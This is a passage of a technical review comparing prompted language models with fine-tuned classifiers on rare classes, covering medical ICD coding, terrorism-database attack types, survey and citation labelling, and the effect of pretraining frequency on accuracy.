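Researchers had looked for an advantage on rare codes since GPT-4 came out. In October 2023, Boyle and colleagues had GPT-4 search down the ICD hierarchy without any fine-tuning. A month later, *Surpassing GPT-4 Medical Coding with a Two-Stage Approach* (Yang, Batra and colleagues, 2023) presented LLM-codex, which is partly a trained classifier, though many later papers cite it as a success for language models. GPT-4 proposes codes for each segment of a note and identifies the sentences that support them. An LSTM, trained on both the hospital's labels and GPT-4's, then accepts or rejects each proposal.

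Yang and colleagues added the second stage because GPT-4 alone proposed far too many codes. On a set of rare diseases with about five training examples per code, the combined system, LLM-codex, had a micro-F1 of 0.302 and a macro-F1 of 0.279. The best fine-tuned rival, MSMN, which uses synonyms of the code descriptions, scored 0.173 and 0.169. The comparison did not include PLM-ICD. The advantage of LLM-codex depended on a shortage of labeled data. For the 50 most frequent codes, it had a higher micro-F1 than its rivals with 1,000 training notes but only matched them with all 8,066.

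*Exploring LLM Multi-Agents for ICD Coding* (2024) used the same kind of rare-code test without training a model. GPT-4 scored a micro-F1 of 0.233 when prompted to reason step by step, and several GPT-4 agents working together scored 0.376. The single prompt beat MSMN's 0.173 without a lookup stage, which favours plain prompting, but GPT-4o, a later model, scored only 0.153 with the same kind of prompt. With the single prompt, GPT-4 had a precision of 0.164 and a recall of 0.402, so it tended to predict too many codes, as Opus later did without tools.

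### Fine-tuning the language model itself

Language models that write out the codes as text can also be fine-tuned. *Instruction-Tuning Large Language Models with Medical Classification Data Improves ICD Coding* (2025) did this for German tumour diagnoses. Accuracy rose by around 40 percentage points for most models, much more than it did from adding labelled examples to the prompt. Fine-tuning also almost eliminated invalid codes.

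Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Post-Training Turn LLMs into Good Medical Coders?*, compared this approach with PLM-ICD on the same MIMIC-IV data. They first fine-tuned their larger model, a 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3, on notes paired with their codes. They then used reinforcement learning, in which the model writes several answers to each note and training favours those with the highest F1. In a final variant, they added codes the model had previously missed to the training prompts as hints, giving priority to rare ones.

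| System | Micro-F1, 50 frequent codes | Macro-F1, 50 frequent codes | Micro-F1, full set | Macro-F1, full set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PLM-ICD | 0.735 | 0.683 | 0.596 | 0.237 |
| Qwen3, best prompt | 0.117 | 0.085 | 0.030 | 0.002 |
| Qwen3, fine-tuned | 0.730 | 0.703 | 0.520 | 0.200 |
| Qwen3, with reinforcement learning | 0.736 | 0.698 | 0.586 | 0.206 |
| Qwen3, with hints as well | 0.734 | 0.701 | 0.587 | 0.212 |

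On 50 frequent codes, the fine-tuned language model matched PLM-ICD. On the full code set, reinforcement learning nearly closed the gap in micro-F1 but barely changed macro-F1. For a smaller Qwen model, it lowered macro-F1 from 0.118 to 0.108. The reward was the F1 of each note's code list, and frequent codes make up most of those lists. PLM-ICD also scores every code for every note, whereas a model that writes its answer has to produce a rare code on its own.

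The near-zero prompted scores are poor evidence against prompting, because the model was small and had to recall exact code numbers from memory, without a list of codes or any way to look them up. The full set also left out codes with fewer than ten training examples. *Beyond ICD Codes* kept every code in MIMIC-IV, and its fine-tuned model had a similar micro-F1 of 0.589 but a macro-F1 of only 0.120. The two studies used different models, but macro-F1 scores are not comparable between studies that treat the rarest codes differently.

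Cook, Wyatt and colleagues (2026) report a much larger improvement in *Training a Large Language Model for Medical Coding*. To protect patients' privacy, they fine-tuned Llama 3 70B on artificial notes. For each one, they drew an ICD code at random, had a language model add plausible accompanying codes and write a note to match, then labelled the note with the help of a search over code descriptions. Fine-tuning raised the model's F1 for exact codes from 0.180 to 0.704.

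The only baseline was that untrained model, prompted without retrieval, so the result shows that fine-tuning beats a bare prompt, but not that it beats PLM-ICD or a system with lookup. The test notes also came from the same artificial process as the training notes. When experts reviewed the labels on 100 artificial charts, the model's F1 against the labels they accepted was 0.44, with recall of 0.86 and precision of 0.32.

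Scores for frequent categories of codes were consistently high, while those for rare categories varied widely. Cook and colleagues suggest that the remaining errors on rare codes come more from vague documentation than from a shortage of examples. They did not test this separately, though codes for social circumstances, which are often only implied in notes, scored lower (0.77) than codes for frailty (0.87).

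The most detailed breakdown by frequency comes from Frick, Fast and colleagues (2026), in *MERLIN-DDx*. Their models predict the codes a patient will have at discharge from what doctors knew on arrival, a harder task than coding a finished summary. To keep it manageable, they cut each code to its first three characters. They fine-tuned Qwen3 models on 7,299 admissions in two ways, either with the correct codes alone or with written reasoning that the researchers had checked against a medical reference and the patient's recorded diagnoses. The mean F1 per code in each frequency band was:

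| Model | 100 or more examples | 10 to 99 | Fewer than 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B, untuned | 0.124 | 0.055 | 0.009 |
| Fine-tuned on codes | 0.308 | 0.114 | 0.024 |
| Fine-tuned with reasoning | 0.324 | 0.153 | 0.036 |
| Qwen3 32B, untuned | 0.263 | 0.132 | 0.057 |
| Fine-tuned on codes | 0.370 | 0.179 | 0.073 |
| Fine-tuned with reasoning | 0.401 | 0.233 | 0.096 |

Fine-tuning improved F1 in every frequency band, unlike in the Amazon image study, where rare classes fell below the zero-shot level. Here the untuned models already scored so low on rare codes that their scores could not fall much. The rarest codes had the largest relative gains at 8B, where their F1 quadrupled, and at 14B, where it doubled. At 32B the middle band had a slightly larger relative gain. In absolute terms the frequent codes gained most at every size, so fine-tuning widened the gap between frequent and rare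 codes. The best model's F1 was still below 0.10 on codes with fewer than ten examples.

Frick and colleagues also compared their models with fine-tuned classifiers that share PLM-ICD's general approach. The best classifier trained on the same small set of admissions had a macro-F1 of 0.082, compared with 0.131 for the untuned Qwen3 32B. A classifier trained on the full data, with 50 to 80 times as many admissions, scored 0.255, compared with 0.209 for the best fine-tuned Qwen3. However, this classifier produced many more false alarms. It assigned 33.6 codes per admission, three times as many as Qwen3, and its micro-F1 was much lower (0.293 against 0.507).

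## Comparisons in social and political text classification

A plain prompt should have a better chance on rare classes in social and political texts than in medical coding. Medical coders choose among thousands of codes and need reference books to do it, while social scientists usually sort texts into at most a few dozen categories with everyday names, such as "hijacking" or "kidnapping". A model trained on newspapers does not need to look up these terms.

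The most detailed comparison uses the Global Terrorism Database, a University of Maryland collection of more than 200,000 attacks between 1970 and 2020. Each attack can have several of nine types. Meher fine-tuned ModernBERT, a successor to BERT from 2024, on the 170,623 attacks before 2017 and tested it on the 37,709 later ones. The paper also gives scores for two other fine-tuned models. ConfliBERT is a BERT-style model that political scientists pretrained on 33 million tokens of text about armed conflict, and ConflLlama is a Llama model with 8 billion parameters. The F1 scores on the full test set were:

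| Attack type | Training examples | Test examples | ModernBERT | ConfliBERT | ConflLlama |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bombing | 83,710 | 14,578 | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.91 |
| Armed assault | 43,425 | 10,365 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.69 |
| Assassination | 18,575 | 2,990 | 0.66 | 0.79 | 0.66 |
| Attack on a facility | 11,111 | 4,176 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.67 |
| Kidnapping | 10,789 | 3,523 | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.84 |
| Unknown | 6,485 | 4,328 | 0.59 | 0.61 | 0.47 |
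| Barricade (siege with hostages) | 948 | 233 | 0.24 | 0.49 | 0.37 |
| Unarmed assault | 938 | 309 | 0.31 | 0.66 | 0.54 |
| Hijacking | 613 | 154 | 0.37 | 0.70 | 0.63 |

ModernBERT does worst on the three rarest types, but frequency only partly explains the differences in its scores. It scores 0.92 on kidnappings but 0.66 on assassinations, even though assassinations have more training examples, because summaries of assassinations often read like summaries of armed assaults.

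Meher attributes the low scores on rare types to a scarcity of data that neither weighting nor specialised pretraining can fully overcome. But 613 hijackings is a lot of examples, given that in medical coding, extra examples of a code stopped helping at roughly 100. ConfliBERT scored 0.70 on hijackings on the same task, so the labelled data can support a much better classifier than ModernBERT. Part of the gap between the two models may have other causes, since Meher took ConfliBERT's results from earlier work instead of retraining it under identical conditions.

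### Weights that should have cancelled the prior

Meher multiplies the loss on each positive example of an attack type by the total number of attacks divided by the number of attacks of that type. The weight is 2.04 for bombings and 277.89 for hijackings. In a yes-or-no decision, a weight of w adds log w to the logit the classifier should learn. For hijackings, the weight adds log 277.89, or 5.6, which cancels the class prior's contribution of log(613/170,010), or −5.6.

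A classifier trained this way should label many attacks as hijackings, catching most of the real ones but raising many false alarms. ModernBERT found only 40 of the 154 hijackings, and its F1 of 0.37 implies that it flagged only about 60 attacks. The weights may have lost their effect as the network came to fit its training data, as theory predicts for flexible networks. Or the reported run may not have used them, since the paper's limitations section lists class-weighted losses among the techniques that could still narrow the gap.

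With these weights, the three rarest types would have added about 0.17 to the average training loss per decision if ModernBERT had missed as large a share of them in training as in testing. Meher reports a total training loss of only 0.14 for the last pass through the data. Either the network fitted the rare training examples far better than new ones, or it trained without the weights. The study is therefore poor evidence about what a working correction could achieve.

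Meher also reports an AUC of 0.63 for ModernBERT on hijackings, but this number may not measure ranking. A classifier that outputs only yes or no has an AUC of (1 + recall − false-positive rate)/2, which gives 0.63 for a recall of 40/154 and almost no false alarms. The same formula reproduces the reported 0.58 for barricade incidents and 0.67 for unarmed assaults. If the AUCs were computed this way, the 0.63 doesn't support Meher's interpretation that the model can rank hijackings to some degree and that a better threshold might therefore recover some of the loss.

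ConfliBERT's AUC of 0.89 on hijackings cannot have been calculated from yes-or-no answers, because its recall of 98/154 would limit such an AUC to 0.82. If this inference from the published figures is right, the paper's AUC comparison is between two different quantities, and nobody has yet tested whether a lower threshold would have helped ModernBERT find hijackings.

### A lead of one hijacking

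Meher then prompted six language models to classify 2,000 attacks from the test set. The strongest was Gemini 3 Flash, a fast and fairly cheap Google model. The table compares its F1 scores with those of Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, and two of the fine-tuned classifiers on the same attacks.

| Attack type | ConfliBERT | ModernBERT | Gemini 3 Flash | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
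| Bombing | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.87 |
| Kidnapping | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.82 |
| Armed assault | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| Unknown | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.07 | 0.03 |
| Unarmed assault | 0.55 | 0.19 | 0.50 | 0.34 |
| Barricade | 0.35 | 0.00 | 0.38 | 0.35 |
| Hijacking | 0.67 | 0.43 | 0.77 | 0.55 |
| Macro-F1, all nine types | 0.708 | 0.580 | 0.602 | 0.526 |
| Micro-F1 | 0.831 | 0.797 | 0.730 | 0.664 |

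Gemini's results against ModernBERT fit the claim about prompting. Gemini scores lower on micro-F1, slightly higher on macro-F1, and much higher on all three rare types. It scores lower than ConfliBERT on both averages and higher only on hijackings and barricade incidents.

Those two leads rest on very few cases, 8 hijackings and 12 barricade incidents. With 8 hijackings, an F1 of 0.77 is possible only if Gemini identified five and had no false positives. ConfliBERT's 0.67 fits four identified and no false positives, so Gemini may have found only one more hijacking. The Wilson method for small samples gives a range of 0.47 to 0.93 for Gemini's F1 on hijackings. On barricade incidents, Gemini's 0.38 and ConfliBERT's 0.35 could come from three correct identifications each, with one false positive for Gemini and two for ConfliBERT.

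The full test set gives a steadier estimate for ConfliBERT, but Meher did not run Gemini on it. ConfliBERT scored 0.49 on all 233 barricade incidents, compared with 0.35 on the sample, where Gemini scored 0.38. At the prices listed in the paper, running Gemini on the full test set would have cost about ten dollars.

The paper describes the prompted models as zero-shot, but the prompt printed in its appendix contains five labelled examples. They cover six of the nine types, including a barricade incident, but not hijackings, unarmed assaults or "Unknown". Gemini's result on hijackings is therefore close to a true zero-shot result, unlike its result on barricade incidents.

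The prompt probably held the models back. It names the attack types without defining them, and it requires their probabilities to add up to one even though an attack can have several types. In the fifth example, a hotel siege receives 0.3 for bombing, 0.3 for armed assault and 0.4 for barricade incident. A cut-off of 0.5, which the fine-tuned ModernBERT used for each type, would leave such an attack with no label.

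Prompting results differ for smaller open models. Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters had a macro-F1 of 0.214 when prompted, while ConflLlama, a fine-tuned Llama of the same size, had 0.610. ConflLlama also scored higher on hijackings (0.50 against 0.14), barricade incidents (0.25 against 0.03) and unarmed assaults (0.48 against 0.02). A small model may be unable to apply a list of nine labels reliably even if it can recognize a hijacking.

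### Categories defined by what is missing

Gemini did worst by far on "Unknown", the third most common type in the test set. All six prompted models scored below 0.2 on it. Without that type, Gemini's macro-F1 would rise from 0.60 to 0.67 and ConfliBERT's from 0.71 to 0.72, cutting the gap between them by more than half.

The other eight types describe what happened, while "Unknown" means that the coders could not tell what kind of attack it was. The models were instructed to use it when the description is vague or unclear, but a clear description can still leave the type open. For example, if a report states that villagers found a local official shot dead by the road, a language model will probably choose the most plausible type, perhaps assassination, where a coder might choose "Unknown". How much evidence the coders required before naming a type is a convention that a model can learn from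 the labelled examples but not from the nine category names.

Fine-tuned models only partly learned the "Unknown" class. ConfliBERT labelled 1,717 of the 4,328 "Unknown" attacks as armed assaults. The learned class prior was also out of date, because "Unknown" grew from 3.8% of attacks before 2017 to 11.5% afterwards.

The same weakness appeared in German survey answers. In *Ain't Nothing But a Survey?*, von der Heyde, Haensch and colleagues (2025) used three models to sort 5,072 answers about why people take part in a survey panel into 22 categories. Two of these were catch-alls: "no reason", for answers such as "don't know" and "???", and "other", for meaningful answers that fitted nowhere else. Human coders used only incentive, interest and fun more often than these two. The prompted models scored around 0.9 on those three categories and between 0.02 and 0.3 on the catch-alls.

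Fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-4o on 4,048 of the coded answers raised its macro-F1 from 0.71, its best prompted score, to 0.87. Most of the gain came from the catch-all categories. A support vector machine, an older kind of classifier that Haensch and others had trained on about 5,000 of the same answers in an earlier study, also outperformed prompting. Its median F1 across categories was 0.83, compared with 0.72 for the best prompt and 0.88 for the fine-tuned GPT-4o. The fine-tuned model's scores come from 1,024 held-out answers, and the prompted scores from all 5,072.

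Among the remaining categories, the prompted models' scores tended to fall as the categories became rarer. Their prompts contained either no examples or one per category, so a learned bias toward common categories cannot explain the decline. The rarer categories are probably harder to recognise.

Prompted models can also overuse general categories. Bezerra and Amancio (2026), in *Does an LLM Need the Citation Sentence?*, tested how well such models identify why one scientific paper cites another. The most common of the six possible reasons is "background". OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b labelled 148 of 164 background citations correctly, but it labelled 43 of 80 comparisons as background. It recognised only 5 of 16 citations in the rare class "extension", for work that builds on the cited paper. These counts pool four versions of the prompt, so the rare class has only four different test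 sentences.

The models overused "Background" and almost never used "Unknown", though both look like leftover categories. A likely reason is that nearly every citation gives some background, so that label is nearly always defensible, whereas choosing "Unknown" means rejecting a plausible guess.

### False alarms

In an earlier study, *Knowledge Distillation in Automated Annotation*, Pangakis and Wolken (2024) found another difference between prompted and fine-tuned models. They repeated 14 yes-or-no labelling tasks from published social science. The labels came from password-protected archives, so GPT-4 is unlikely to have seen them in pretraining. They prompted the 2023 version of GPT-4 with the original coding instructions, fine-tuned BERT models on 1,000 human labels per task, and used a test set of 1,000 texts for each task.

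Across the tasks, GPT-4 had a median precision of 0.51 and a median recall of 0.80. BERT had the opposite profile, with a precision of 0.71 and a recall of 0.54. The median F1 scores were close, at 0.59 and 0.62. Some of the individual tasks were:

| Does the text... | GPT-4 precision | GPT-4 recall | BERT precision | BERT recall | GPT-4 F1 | BERT F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| refer to a racial or ethnic group? | 0.41 | 0.92 | 0.71 | 0.46 | 0.57 | 0.56 |
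| refer to a religious group? | 0.47 | 0.88 | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.73 |
| refer to a political group? | 0.30 | 0.79 | 0.71 | 0.54 | 0.43 | 0.62 |
| refer to gender or sexuality? | 0.68 | 0.82 | 0.86 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.80 |
| criticise a scientific paper? | 0.48 | 0.63 | 0.76 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.63 |
| talk about the future? | 0.87 | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.85 |

The last task is the only one of these in which most texts belong to the class, and GPT-4's precision there is as good as BERT's. In the tasks with uncommon classes, GPT-4's recall is far above its precision. This pattern is common in the study, but on speeches with a neutral tone towards immigration, GPT-4 had a precision of 0.27 and a recall of 0.25.

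The published scores for the race task are consistent with a test set of 1,000 texts, 26 of which refer to race. On these counts, GPT-4 found 24 of the 26 and wrongly flagged about 35 other texts, a false-positive rate of 3.6%. BERT found 12 and wrongly flagged 5. Their F1 scores are nearly equal because even a low false-positive rate greatly reduces precision when positive texts are rare. If half of the texts referred to race and each model's error rates stayed the same, F1 would be 0.94 for GPT-4 and 0.63 for BERT.

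GPT-4's precision was 0.03 on the rarest label, which came from a dataset of fearful and hateful posts. It apparently found one of about four real cases and produced about 30 false positives. BERT, trained on 1,000 labeled examples, never predicted that label, so its F1 was zero and its accuracy was almost perfect.

A fine-tuned model needs a minimum number of positive examples to compete with a prompted one, and that number varies by model. With 250 training labels, which would contain six or seven references to race, none of the three fine-tuned models flagged any texts in that task. With 1,000 labels, about 26 of them positive, DistilBERT reached an F1 of 0.71 and beat GPT-4, BERT matched GPT-4, and RoBERTa still flagged nothing.

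While revising their prompts, Pangakis and Wolken found that GPT-4's most common mistake was to flag a text because it contained language associated with the category. In the immigration task, GPT-4 counted any speech that mentioned a foreign country as relevant, so they added a sentence to the prompt to exclude those speeches. One round of such changes slightly improved accuracy and F1 in most tasks but lowered recall more often than it raised it.

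Classifiers fine-tuned on a prompted model's labels reproduce its pattern of higher recall than precision. BERT models fine-tuned on 1,000 GPT-4 labels instead of human labels had a median precision of 0.50 and recall of 0.74, almost the same as GPT-4.

### Counting opposition to shelters

False positives do the most harm when someone uses the labels to estimate how common an opinion is. For *Not in My Backyard*, Karr, Herbst and colleagues (2025) worked with two charities in South Bend, Indiana, that wanted to track attitudes to homeless people. Three trained annotators labelled 1,698 texts from social media, news and council meetings in ten US cities, using 16 categories. One category, "not in my backyard", covered opposition to local shelters or housing. At least two annotators had to agree on a label, which left 42 texts (2.5%) in this category.

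All six prompted models used this label too often. Grok 4 exceeded the true share of about 2.5% by 2.4 percentage points, GPT-4.1 by 4.0, Gemini 2.5 Pro by 4.8 and the small Qwen 2.5 model by 27.4. GPT-4.1 therefore flagged about 6.5% of the texts. Even if both models had caught every real case, only 38% of GPT-4.1's flags and 8% of Qwen's could have been correct.

The models instead underestimate common labels. The annotators found a factual claim in 83% of the texts, and all six models underestimated that share, by an average of 30.5 percentage points. Ten of the other labels occur in fewer than 10% of the texts and have enough positive examples to measure. Averaged over the six models, the estimated share was too high for eight of these ten. The two exceptions were genuine and rhetorical questions, which usually have a question mark to identify them.

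A model with no knowledge of the base rates would overestimate rare labels and underestimate common ones. Karr and colleagues also found a more specific cause. They examined 117 texts that at least three models had wrongly flagged as opposition. Of these, 90% contained words about housing or homelessness and 33% contained question marks, compared with 72% and 10% of the texts that the models had correctly left unflagged. Verbs of opposition appeared in only 9% of the false alarms, about half the rate in genuine cases. The models seem to have mistaken discussion of housing for opposition to it. In one text that five of the six models flagged, the writer complained that everyone wants affordable housing but nobody will give up a garage and a backyard.

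The human labels are also unreliable. All three annotators agreed on only 4 of the 42 positive texts, and another 135 texts had a single positive vote. On Reddit posts, the share that the models' combined vote marked positive was 10.9 points above the annotators' share when a positive label required two annotators' votes, but 5.3 points below it when one vote was enough. Some of the apparent false positives are texts on which people disagree.

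Prompt changes that did not alter the categories' meaning also affected the results. Shuffling the order of items in Qwen's prompt reduced the share of texts it flagged as opposition from 40% to 13%, still five times the true share. Requiring half of the six models to agree reduced the overestimate to 5.7 percentage points with no examples in the prompt and to 2.8 points with five examples.

Karr and colleagues also compared the prompted models with fine-tuned ones. ModernBERT trained only on the human labels had an average macro-F1 of 25.5 across the four kinds of source. Only 42 of the labelled texts were positive for opposition to shelters, and fewer than 30 of those were available for training. ModernBERT trained instead on about 48,000 texts labelled by GPT-4.1 reached 35.2, while GPT-4.1, prompted without examples, scored 41.6. The second ModernBERT had a higher micro-F1 than GPT-4.1,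 at 67.7 compared with 61.5. The researchers scored the models on different portions of the labelled texts, so small differences mean little.

The fine-tuned model, ModernBERT, had one clear advantage. It had learned from GPT-4.1's inflated labels, but the researchers removed the inflation by choosing a separate threshold for each label using half of the human-labelled texts. On the other half, its estimate of how common opposition is matched the annotators'. However, totals can match because errors cancel out, and anyone with a few hundred human labels could similarly tune the thresholds of a prompted model that returned probabilities.

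### Answers that are not on the list

A BERT classifier can only assign classes from its list, but a prompted language model may generate an answer that matches no label. How a study handles these answers can change its result for a rare class.

Suppose a prompted model reads the bank's ten fraud reports and labels six "fraud", one "ordinary" and three "phishing complaint", which is not on the list of labels. Recall on fraud is 60% if the three count as errors, 86% (6/7) if they are dropped from the test, and 90% if phishing is treated as a kind of fraud. Over 1,000 messages, the same choice changes accuracy by at most 0.3 percentage points.

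The German survey study counted answers without a usable label as misses, because dropping them would have inflated the scores of categories in which a model labelled only the easy cases. Almost all of GPT-4o's missing labels were for answers that people had coded as "no reason". It gave no usable label to more than 60% of these, apparently because it treated entries such as "xxx" as having nothing to classify. After fine-tuning, only 4 of 1,024 answers had no label, and all four were of this kind. Missing labels explain only part of GPT-4o's trouble with catch-all categories, since it labelled the "other" answers but got most of them wrong.

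A related problem arises when a model never uses a label. Without examples in the prompt, the small Llama model in the same study never assigned an answer to "learning", so its precision for that category was zero divided by zero. If a program leaves such a category out of the macro average, the model gets a higher score than if the program enters a zero. Undefined precision is most likely with rare categories, particularly in small test sets.

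Invalid labels are uncommon in strong models. *State of the Art in Text Classification for South Slavic Languages* (Kuzman Pungeršek, Rupnik and colleagues, 2025) tested nine language models, prompting them to answer with a number that stood for a label. A distilled version of DeepSeek-R1 with 14 billion parameters, which ranked last on every test, returned invalid labels for 8% of news articles and 4% of web pages. Four other models did so in fewer than 1% of cases.

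Software can prevent the problem by restricting a model to words that continue a valid label. Bezerra and Amancio did this for six of their eight models. The serving software for gpt-oss-20b ignored the restriction without reporting an error, and a distilled DeepSeek model rejected about one request in five. For these two, a program searched the free text for the last label that the model had named without hedging. The DeepSeek model had the lowest average scores of the eight, which the researchers attributed to the search program, although gpt-oss-20b relied on the same program and was practically tied for the best.

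Forcing a model to give a valid answer also changes how errors count. An invalid answer counts only as a miss for the correct class, while a forced wrong answer also counts as a false alarm for another class. If that other class is rare, a few such answers can halve its precision.

### Where fine-tuned models kept their lead

The South Slavic study compared nine prompted models with fine-tuned BERT-like models on 14 test sets in English, Bosnian, Croatian, Macedonian, Serbian and Slovenian. GPT-5 had the best average rank, 2.29, followed by GPT-4o with 2.36. The fine-tuned models came third with 3.21, ahead of Gemini 2.5 Flash and six other prompted models. None of the prompts contained labelled examples.

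Whether prompted models or fine-tuned classifiers did better depended on the task. Most prompted models matched or beat a classifier trained on 13,000 human labels at sorting parliamentary speeches into three sentiment classes. Fine-tuned classifiers beat most prompted models at sorting speeches into 22 topics, news articles into 17 topics, and web pages into eight genres. Kuzman Pungeršek and colleagues attribute the difference to sentiment being a general notion, whereas genres and policy topics follow specific guidelines that a classifier can learn from examples. The "Unknown" class in the terrorism database is an extreme example of a label that depends on such guidelines.

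These results are weak evidence about rare classes, because the topic test sets and the South Slavic genre sets are roughly balanced. The English genre set is a random sample of 272 web pages, and its rarest genre, legal text, has only one page. That page can account for up to an eighth of the macro-F1 score, which averages over eight genres. Two of the fine-tuned classifiers were also trained without human labels. A prompted language model labelled their training data, which consisted of 15,000 news articles and about 30,000 speeches. GPT-4o labelled the speeches, so comparing the speech classifier with GPT-4o compares it with the source of its own training labels.

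In the citation study, which used skewed classes and human labels, fine-tuning achieved higher macro-F1 than prompting. On ACL-ARC, a six-class set of computational linguistics citations, the best fine-tuned model averaged 0.70 and the best prompt scored 0.62. On SciCite, which has three broader classes, the scores were 0.85 and 0.76. The prompted models had 8 to 20 billion parameters, so a stronger model might match the fine-tuned results.

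Bezerra and Amancio repeated the fine-tuning on ACL-ARC five times with different random seeds. The best method's macro-F1 ranged from 0.64 to 0.76, so a single training run could have shown a lead over the best prompt of anywhere from 2 to 14 points. The test sample has only 92 citations.

On SciCite, adding a definition and an illustration of each label to a prompt with three examples raised the macro-F1 of gpt-oss-20b from 0.66 to 0.76 and that of Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning from 0.63 to 0.66. The 0.10 gain for gpt-oss-20b is as large as fine-tuning's remaining lead. Gemini's prompt for the terrorism database had no definitions, so its scores there may understate how well a prompted model can apply the labels "barricade incident" and "unarmed assault".

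## Labels that are rare in the pretraining data as well

A definition in the prompt helps less if the pretraining data contains almost nothing about the concept it defines. How often a class occurs in a task's labelled data (its task frequency) can differ widely from how often its concept occurs in the model's pretraining text or images (its pretraining frequency). Hijackings make up only 0.4% of the training examples in the terrorism database, but newspapers have written about them for decades. An obscure plant species is likely to be rare both in a botanist's labelled photographs and on the web.

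| | Common in pretraining data | Rare in pretraining data |
|---|---|---|
| Many labelled examples | Bombings in the terrorism database | The night snake in the full ImageNet |
| Few labelled examples | Hijackings in the terrorism database | An obscure species in a plant collection |

Prompting should help most with hijackings. A fine-tuned classifier has only 613 examples to learn from and a class prior that counts against the label, while a prompted model's pretraining data probably included far more than 613 reports. For the plant species, a prompted model also avoids the class prior but has little other evidence to use, whereas a fine-tuned classifier is at least trained on the few labelled photographs. Fine-tuning should do much better on the night snake, which has hundreds of labelled images.

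The iNaturalist results from Shi and colleagues fit this account, since prompted CLIP could name hardly any of the rare species and the fine-tuned version named most of them. The plant images in *Cross-Prompt Inference Mitigates Rare-Class Suppression in Imbalanced VLM Finetuning* are a less certain case. They had the lowest zero-shot recall of the paper's six datasets, but the researchers did not measure pretraining frequency, and the plant classes also looked more alike than the classes in most of the other datasets. Rare plants had similarity scores of up to 0.850 with their nearest frequent class, well above the scores for rare dishes.

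### Facts that few documents mention

In the best-known early measurement, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022, *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*) used trivia questions to study how many pretraining documents a model needs to learn a fact. For a question about Dante's birthplace, they counted the documents that mention both Dante and Florence. They found these documents with software that recognises names, which took about three weeks to process 2.1 terabytes of text. The models then answered the questions from memory, with four solved examples in the prompt.

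BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, answered 25% of the questions correctly when about 10 pretraining documents were relevant and over 55% when about 10,000 were. Accuracy rose roughly 10 points for every tenfold increase in relevant documents. On such a curve, adding 90 documents about a fact that has 10 raises accuracy as much as adding 9,000 about a fact that has 1,000. Fine-tuned medical coding models showed a similar logarithmic relationship between performance and task frequency.

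Questions about rare facts might simply be harder, so Kandpal and colleagues ran two checks. In the first, human annotators who could read the relevant background text were most accurate on the questions with the fewest relevant documents in the pretraining data, the opposite of the models' pattern.

In the second experiment, the researchers trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters twice, once on a full web corpus and once on the same corpus without any of the documents relevant to a sample of the questions. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that had many relevant documents. It hardly fell on questions that had few, because the model trained on the full corpus could not answer those either. This is good evidence that models learn the answers from the relevant documents. The experiment does not show how accuracy changes with the number of relevant documents, because the researchers removed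 all of them rather than some. The second model also had 30% fewer training steps, which may explain a little of the drop.

The counts are rough. The researchers read 300 of the documents their method selected and found that 33% contained the answer and another 27% contained something relevant.

### Concepts that few captions mention

Two studies from 2024 did the same for image-and-text models such as CLIP, which learn from pictures with captions. Neither used any labelled training images from the task, so a label's frequency in the task's training data could not affect the results.

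Parashar, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *The Neglected Tails in Vision-Language Models*, counted the pretraining captions for each class by asking ChatGPT for synonyms of the class name and searching the captions for all of them. A second language model discarded irrelevant matches, such as "tiger shark" in a search for tigers. On ImageNet, the accuracy of OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP, was 55.2% on the 20% of classes with the fewest captions and 64.8% on the rest. A version trained on about five times as many captions scored 61.0% and 68.0%, so more data narrowed the gap from 9.6 points to 7. The night snake was among the rarest classes, and CLIP recognised fewer than 10% of its pictures.

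Part of the deficit came from the class name rather than the concept. "ATM" appears in captions ten times as often as "cash machine", and a prompt with the more common name works better. Parashar and colleagues replaced every class name with its most frequent synonym. Across nine datasets, this raised accuracy by 4.4 points on the rare classes and 2.1 on the others. (GPT-3's preference for common label words is a separate effect, because it influences the model's answers whatever the input.) The low score on iNaturalist may also be partly due to names, since the researchers cite earlier work in which models recognised species better by their common English names than by their Latin ones.

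In *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) worked on a larger scale, with 4,029 concepts, five pretraining datasets and 34 models, 10 of which were versions of CLIP. They counted an image as an example of a concept only when the concept appeared in the caption and an image-tagging program also found it in the picture. Accuracy again rose linearly with the logarithm of the count. More than two thirds of the concepts were almost absent from the pretraining data relative to its size.

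One test set contains 130,000 images of the 290 rarest concepts, including eggnog, the wormsnake and the tropical kingbird. CLIP models scored up to 20 points lower on it than on ImageNet, though the gap was smaller for larger models. According to *Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks* (2025), how often two objects each appear in the pretraining data also predicts how well CLIP recognises them together.

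### What current models know and what they can recall

Kandpal and colleagues estimated from the 2022 results that a model like BLOOM would need more than 10^18 parameters, millions of times its size, to match people on questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents. Newer models have made that extrapolation look much too pessimistic, at least for facts on Wikipedia.

*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models encode and know 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. A model "encodes" a fact if it can produce it after reading the passage that leads up to it. It "knows" the fact if it can answer four questions about it, two in each direction (for example, from a band to the venue of its first concert, and from the venue to the band). GPT-5 and Gemini 3 encoded 95% to 98% of the facts, but without reasoning first they failed to recall 25% to 33%.

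In these models, the gap between popular and rare facts was only a few points for encoding but often more than 25 points for recall. Some of this difference probably comes from the definitions, because a fact counted as encoded if the model succeeded on at least one of two tasks, but as recalled only if it succeeded on all four questions. When the models could reason before answering, they recovered 40% to 65% of the facts they had encoded but could not recall directly. Rare facts were among those that gained most.

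This is encouraging for prompted classifiers, because a model given a list of labels in the prompt doesn't have to recall a name. In the same study, models did worse on questions in the reverse direction than on direct ones, but not when they could choose from four answers. If the same is true of rare concepts, the recall figures overstate how much worse a prompted classifier does on them. However, the study did not test classification, and facts with a Wikipedia article are not among the rarest.

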